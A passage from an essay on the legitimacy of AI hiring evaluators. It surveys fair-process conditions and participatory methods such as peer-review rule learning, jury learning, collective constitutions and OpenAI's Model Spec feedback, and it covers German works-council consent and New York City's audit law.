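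Fishkin thinks a severe bottleneck often infringes equal opportunity even if it is legitimate. That sounds wrong for surgeons, since every hospital should turn away people who can't operate safely. It is more plausible as a demand for several routes into surgery and for other good careers, with the safety standard unchanged.

It is uncertain how uniform hiring has become. Workday argues that employers that share a vendor may configure its product differently. But buying from different vendors may not make hiring much less uniform, because the nine evaluators of cover letters and CVs agreed closely with one another.

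How widely an evaluator is used affects who has a claim to decide its criteria. In the example, neither firm acted unreasonably, and neither could have prevented the loss alone. A regulator can check whether the same people lose out everywhere, so it has a reason to examine a widely used evaluator that it lacks for one bakery's idea of a good baker. But Fishkin also wants many sources of authority over what counts as success. A single national rubric would be as narrow a bottleneck as a dominant vendor's, even if a parliament had approved it. A regulator that accepted this would require a variety of criteria instead of choosing them itself. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to decisions so that the same people do not lose out everywhere.

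### Legitimacy without agreement

If several claims are partly right and people still disagree about merit, an employer needs some way to make a decision that the losers have reason to accept. Norman Daniels, whose account of merit as productivity appeared earlier, faced a similar problem in medicine with the psychiatrist James Sabin. Health insurers have to refuse some treatments, and people disagree about which principles should guide them. In *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002), Daniels and Sabin proposed four conditions for a fair process, which carry over to hiring fairly easily:

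1. Publicity: the employer publishes its criteria, its trade-off rule and its reasons for them.
2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to filling the job.
3. Appeal: applicants can challenge a decision, and the employer revises the standard if a challenge or new evidence reveals a fault.
4. Enforcement: someone makes sure that the employer meets the other three conditions.

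The software firm could meet all four with an evaluator that predicts first-year sales. An applicant who thinks it should give more weight to keeping customers would still be rejected, but she would know why, and the firm would have to answer her argument. American disparate-impact law gives her no right to either unless the standard also excludes a protected group. The EU's AI Act comes closer, but the document it requires from providers goes to regulators, which does not satisfy publicity.

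Employers will worry that applicants who know the criteria will game them. Some applicants will, and language models make it easy to echo a rubric. Schools have long dealt with this by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam questions secret. An employer could similarly publish what it values without publishing the test.

Two philosophers apply to AI in general the idea of public justification, which means giving reasons that people with different values can all accept. In "Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence" (2022), Iason Gabriel argues that AI must meet this standard when it helps to run the institutions that shape people's life chances. In "Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation" (2024), Seth Lazar argues that those who exercise power through algorithms owe an explanation to the wider political community as well as to the person affected, so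 that citizens can judge whether the power is legitimate. Lazar also distinguishes what power is used for from how it is used and who uses it, so a vendor with excellent criteria could still lack the authority to impose them.

None of this guarantees a just standard. The firm that wants workers too desperate to complain could announce that it prefers people with few other options because they stay longer, which is an honest reason that bears on its costs. It could hear appeals from applicants who say they are more desperate than their scores suggest, and an inspector could confirm that it followed its rules. The standard would still fail on relevance, because fair-minded people would reject the reason. But that judgment comes from a view about how employers may treat people, which the procedure does not supply and people may disagree about.

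The conditions still expose many problems. Few firms would want to print that sentence in an advertisement. New Haven never showed why its 60/40 weighting suited the job, and the conditions would have required the city to give a reason before anyone sat the exam. The Merit Hiring Plan met the publicity condition, since every applicant could read the question, but it failed the relevance condition for crane operators. Enforcement took more than fifteen months and did not cover the essays that applicants had already written.

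Requiring public justification is less likely to rule out standards that most of a society is willing to defend. Until 1973, Ireland's civil service required most women to resign when they married. An elected parliament openly upheld the rule, and many people thought the reasons for it were good. A defender of fair procedures can argue that legitimacy differs from justice, and that a citizen may accept a decision as legitimate while campaigning against it. Campaigners eventually won, after a government commission recommended ending the bar. But Irish women had been able to vote on equal terms with men since 1922, and for half a century this did not protect their jobs. Gabriel therefore requires AI systems to support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, in addition to being publicly justified.

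## Trials of opening the choice to the people affected

Few employers have asked the people they judge to help write the standard. Academic conferences, charities, AI companies and legislatures have tried to share similar choices with the people affected, and their attempts differ mainly in how much those people could change.

### Learning the reviewers' trade-off rule

Computer science conferences ask reviewers to score each paper on criteria such as novelty and technical quality, then give an overall recommendation. Reviewers weigh the criteria differently, so whether a paper is accepted depends partly on who reviews it. The organisers of one large conference, AAAI 2013, hoped to favour exciting papers over safe ones. They told reviewers to strongly accept any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and had no 1s, but many reviewers ignored the instructions. Noothigattu,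 Shah and Procaccia point out in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) that a paper that was very clear but below average in every other respect would have qualified.

Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia propose learning the rule from the reviews instead. They look for one function from criterion scores to recommendations that fits all the reviewers' recommendations as closely as possible. The only constraint is that a paper at least as good as another on every criterion never gets a lower recommendation.

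Somebody has to define "as close as possible", and the definition affects whose disagreement counts. If reviewer i gives paper a the criterion scores xᵢₐ and the recommendation yᵢₐ, the error of the function f is |yᵢₐ − f(xᵢₐ)|. The researchers raise each reviewer's errors to a power p, add them up and take the pth root, then combine the reviewers' totals in the same way with a power q. The loss is [Σᵢ (Σₐ |yᵢₐ − f(xᵢₐ)|ᵖ)^(q/p)]^(1/q). A high p gives more weight to large errors on single papers, and a high q gives more weight to the reviewers with the largest total errors.

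Nobody knows the correct verdict on a paper, so the researchers could not choose p and q by testing. They set three axioms:

1. Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the function gives it too.
2. Efficiency: if one paper's recommendations, sorted from lowest to highest, are each at least as high as another's, it can't end up below the other.
3. Strategyproofness: no reviewer can pull the results closer to their own view by misreporting it.

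Only p = q = 1, which adds the absolute errors, satisfies all three. The proof covers the case where everyone reviews every paper and agrees on its criterion scores. In that case, the method gives each paper the median recommendation. If five reviewers recommend 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9, the median is 6. The reviewer who gave 9 can't raise the median by giving 10 instead, though doing so would raise the mean from 5.8 to 6.

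The researchers applied the method to 9,197 reviews from another conference, IJCAI 2017. When they selected as many papers as the conference had accepted, 79.2% of their selections matched the conference's. They consider their list better because it represents the community's opinion. The list does reflect how reviewers usually weigh papers, but the reviewers never saw or approved the rule that the method learned from their reviews. If most reviewers undervalue novelty, the rule will also give it too little weight.

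*No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) objects that the median discards too much. If four reviewers give one paper 8, 8, 3 and 8 and another 8, 8, 9 and 8, both get 8, although the reviewers clearly liked the second more. Barceló and colleagues prove that no method that respects unanimous verdicts and changes smoothly with the scores can both register every such difference and be strategyproof. They also drop the assumption that reviewers agree on the criterion scores, and show that a dishonest reviewer can then move the result a long way with a tiny misreport. Raters often do disagree on such scores, as Pan and colleagues found with chatbot answers.

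According to Barceló and colleagues, the organisers of AAAI 2022 used the method to identify reviews that weighed the criteria unusually. This is safer than using it to replace recommendations, because an organiser can still decide that the reviewer was right.

### Votes by model and by jury

Those reviewers supplied data for a rule that other people designed. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues asked people to build the rule themselves. They worked with donors, volunteer drivers, recipient organisations and staff at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to organisations serving people in need. Each participant saw pairs of possible recipients and chose one from each pair, and a program inferred from these choices how they weighed factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. Participants also wrote a scoring rule directly,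 then picked whichever better reflected their beliefs, the program's model or their own rule.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. A Borda count combines the rankings by giving each recipient more points the higher it ranks in each. The participants also decided how much weight each group's votes should have, and gave the charity's staff nearly half.

When the researchers ran the algorithm on past donations, it sent food to poorer areas than the staff had, without longer drives. The trial was small, but its participants had more control than in most such exercises, because they set the trade-offs and decided who counted for how much. A Borda count tends to favour recipients that everyone ranks fairly high over ones that some rank first and others last. That may be a good compromise for food donations, but a hiring panel that used it would rarely choose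 a candidate who divided opinion.

An organisation can also choose the judges without changing the weights. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system for detecting toxic online comments, a task on which about a third of labellers typically disagree with the rest. Instead of learning the majority's view, as a standard classifier does, the system predicts how each individual labeller would rate a new comment. The operator specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women. The software draws many juries that fit, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

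Eighteen moderators of online communities chose the makeup of juries. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the data would have supplied by default, and this changed 14% of the verdicts. Predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

An employer could use the same idea to put nurses and patients on a jury about good communication and see how the verdict changes with the proportion of each. But Gordon and colleagues' system left the value choice to the moderators, though it made that choice visible. The labellers had no say over the juries or how their ratings were used. A predicted vote also isn't consent, since a real juror might change her mind after hearing the others.

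### Public input on general AI models

AI companies have asked much larger groups how general models should behave. This matters to employers because an evaluator built on such a model inherits its interpretation of words like "honest" or "respectful". In 2023 researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had the public write a "constitution", a list of principles that a model is trained to follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests they considered out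 of scope, leaving 275.

To protect minorities, the researchers grouped participants by voting pattern, which produced two groups. For each statement, they multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other, and they call the result group-aware consensus. If one group were twice as large as the other, both would still have equal weight.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Group-aware consensus |
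|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97% | 70% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

A simple vote would rank the first statement higher, but only the second passes the researchers' cut-off of 0.723. They chose that value because it gave the public constitution 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The product gives a dissenting group something close to a veto, but only if its members vote alike on many issues. People who use screen readers, for example, might be scattered across both groups and unable to block anything. The cut-off also excludes statements that people disagree about. A statement that 60% of each group supported would score 0.36 and be dropped, although a divided public may need guidance on such questions.

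Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people. The two models did equally well at language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The researchers had no direct way to check whether it followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) later tested this for other constitutions and found that models followed principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do. More than half of the public's principles were about what to do.

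The participants also had no say over trade-offs, because the researchers added each principle separately and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. In the terms used for hiring specifications, the public chose the criteria but did not limit how they could be weighted. These models are long obsolete, and the exercise's most lasting effect may be a single principle on respect for disability rights. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added this principle from the research to the constitution behind its products.

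OpenAI ran the main successor in 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. The company picked prompts on which people might reasonably differ. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, ranked the same answers by applying OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how the company's models should behave.

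People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model applied the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec itself.

Researchers and an automated process turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The higher a change ranked in the Spec's hierarchy of rules, the less likely they were to adopt it. Nobody took the final proposals back to the participants. The participants had also judged each behaviour without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI published its data and admitted most of these limits.

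The company also had a fair reason to keep some control. Someone ranking four answers about an election can't see what would happen if a campaign used the same permission to produce a million tailored messages. This justifies a safety veto, but gives the company less claim to make the final decision about which of two harmless answers is better.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still described collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback. In October, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a basis for good judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that few people would object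 to any of the five but that they frequently conflict, so the trade-offs between them matter most.

Developers and users can direct OpenAI's models only within limits the company sets. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Mowshowitz adds that the Spec remains the only source of the highest-level instructions, and that nobody outside the company can override them. An employer that builds an evaluator on one of these models can still choose its own hiring criteria, but the public can only advise on the rules that take priority over those criteria.

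### Defining a quality together

Both companies asked people to judge principles or answers one at a time. In "Democratising Measurement" (2022), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova and the social scientist Mark Fabian argue that the people affected should help write the definitions of some qualities. They are concerned with thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. To say that someone is thriving, for example, is to report facts about her life and to approve of how it is going.

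Alexandrova and Fabian describe three options for a researcher who wants to measure a concept that involves a value judgment. She can treat the word as a technical term and disclaim its ordinary meaning, make the value judgment herself, or leave it to a legitimate political process that includes everyone with a stake. They accept that all three are possible but think the last is the responsible one when the measure will guide public policy, since scientists have no special authority over values.

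"Leadership" and "good communication" are thick concepts too. An employer could define leadership technically as the number of people an applicant has supervised, but managers would still read a high score as praise. The employer's clients and rejected applicants would have no say in whether that praise was deserved.

Alexandrova and Fabian tried their proposal with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity. Researchers, charity staff and people with experience of financial hardship together worked out what thriving means for someone short of money. The trial showed that this can be done, but not that the resulting measure was better than one experts would have written alone. It also helped that a charity and its clients want broadly similar things. An employer and an applicant may disagree about whether modest salary expectations are a virtue, and more discussion might not resolve that.

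The nearest equivalent in hiring is BIAS, an EU-funded research project. *Shifting Paradigms* (Puttick, Rigotti and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in nine countries, where people with different stakes in recruitment discussed mock screening tools. Participants wanted decisions that someone could justify. They also worried that a single model would miss the same unusual candidates every time.

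The team then designed a tool for a partner company. It finds the ten or so past applicants most similar to a new one and suggests "Shortlist", "Longlist" or "Negative" based on what happened to them. Similarity is a weighted sum over attributes such as education and experience. If too few past applicants resemble the new one, the tool can flag her for closer attention, which partly addresses the concern about unusual candidates.

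The weights, however, came from a survey of the partner company's own HR staff. Applicants could influence how the process treated them but not what counted as merit. Puttick and colleagues admit that the staff gave high ratings to university name, district and employment status, which could stand in for class or ethnicity. The verdicts still come from past hiring decisions, which may have been unfair. The researchers report no results from using the tool on real vacancies.

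Turning a survey into one set of weights can also hide a disagreement. In the earlier example, candidate A won clearly with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and candidate B won clearly with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If half the staff prefer the first set and half prefer the second, the average weights are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.3. B then wins by only 0.1, so the candidates look almost equal even though nobody on the staff thinks they are.

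Puttick and colleagues suggest another use for such results, which they call agonistic because it accepts conflict as normal. A tool would show several rankings, each based on a different balance of values, and leave people to argue over them. In the example, A would top one list and B the other. A firm with thousands of applicants could limit the argument to those whose place depended on which list it used.

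### Consent in German law

Unlike these participants, German works councils can block a rule they dislike, because employers need their consent for guidelines on selecting staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board made up of equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. In workplaces with more than 500 employees, the council can also demand that the employer adopt guidelines. In smaller ones, the employer may choose to have none, which leaves the council with nothing to approve.

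The clearest evidence of how councils use this right comes from dismissals. German employers cutting jobs must consider age, length of service, family obligations and disability when they decide whom to dismiss, and many use a points system to do this. One scheme that came before the courts gave one point for each year of age up to 55 and four for each dependent child. In 2005 the Federal Labour Court held that such a scheme needs the council's consent even if the employer will use it only once. If the employer and the council agree on the weights, a court may overturn them only for gross error.

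These points measure a worker's need for the job, not merit. They still show that employers and elected representatives can negotiate an explicit trade-off rule, and that a legal system can give that rule special authority. New Haven's 60/40 split also came from bargaining, but German law specifies how much courts must defer to such an agreement.

The right is narrower for hiring. In 1983 the same court held that a profile of what a particular job requires is not a selection guideline. A council might therefore be able to veto an evaluator's rule for ranking salespeople, but not the employer's decision that the post needs three years in sales. The effect of the 2021 amendment on AI is still unclear because little evidence has been published on how councils have used it in recruitment. Many workers also have no council. According to surveys by the Institute for Employment Research, fewer than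 one in ten eligible private workplaces have one, though these employ roughly two fifths of the workforce.

### Disclosure in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, relies on public disclosure rather than consent. An employer that uses an automated tool to make hiring decisions must have an independent auditor check it every year and must publish a summary. The auditor compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median and divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group. If 55% of men and 44% of women score above the median, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

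This audit shows almost nothing about merit, because auditors don't have to check whether the tool's scores predict good work. The law also doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability, which are central to the case against Workday.

A less famous but more relevant clause requires employers to tell candidates in advance which "job qualifications and characteristics" the tool will use. An applicant could learn from this notice that she will be scored on communication and drive, but not how much each counts, what the cut-off is or why the employer chose those traits. She can ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

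Few applicants see even that much. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers without them may still have complied, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's inspectors had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

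Disclosure could still support participation, because people need to see the criteria before they can challenge them. It would help more if employers also had to publish the weights and the performance measure, and if someone other than the employer decided which tools the law covered.

### Who comes, and what it costs

Organisers tend to invite people they can easily reach, such as survey panels, existing staff or the labellers of an old dataset. Future applicants are hard to reach because nobody knows who they are, but an employer knows who applied last year and could draw a panel from them by lot, including people it rejected. The rejected applicants would bring grievances, and some would want whatever weights would have got them the job. In a large enough panel, those interests would partly cancel out, and most members would resemble next year's applicants more closely than the firm's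 HR staff do.

*The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results can cause "participation fatigue", and people may not return even once if nothing changes. An organiser that can't promise to adopt a group's decision can still tell participants beforehand which parts of the decision are open to them, and commit to publishing a reason for each proposal it rejects.

Participation also takes time. In OpenAI's exercise, a researcher who read the responses noticed things the automated process missed, such as how participants would want a model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read a million people's responses that way. For an employer, the time per applicant depends on how often it will use the result. If twelve people spend three eight-hour days on a specification, they spend 288 hours in total. That is less than two minutes per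 applicant for 10,000 applicants, but 43 minutes each for a single vacancy with 400 applicants, far longer than most recruiters spend on a résumé.

Small employers could share the cost by adopting a specification that a union and a trade association had negotiated for the whole occupation. Applicants would have real representation, but anyone the shared criteria undervalued would be undervalued at every firm that used them.
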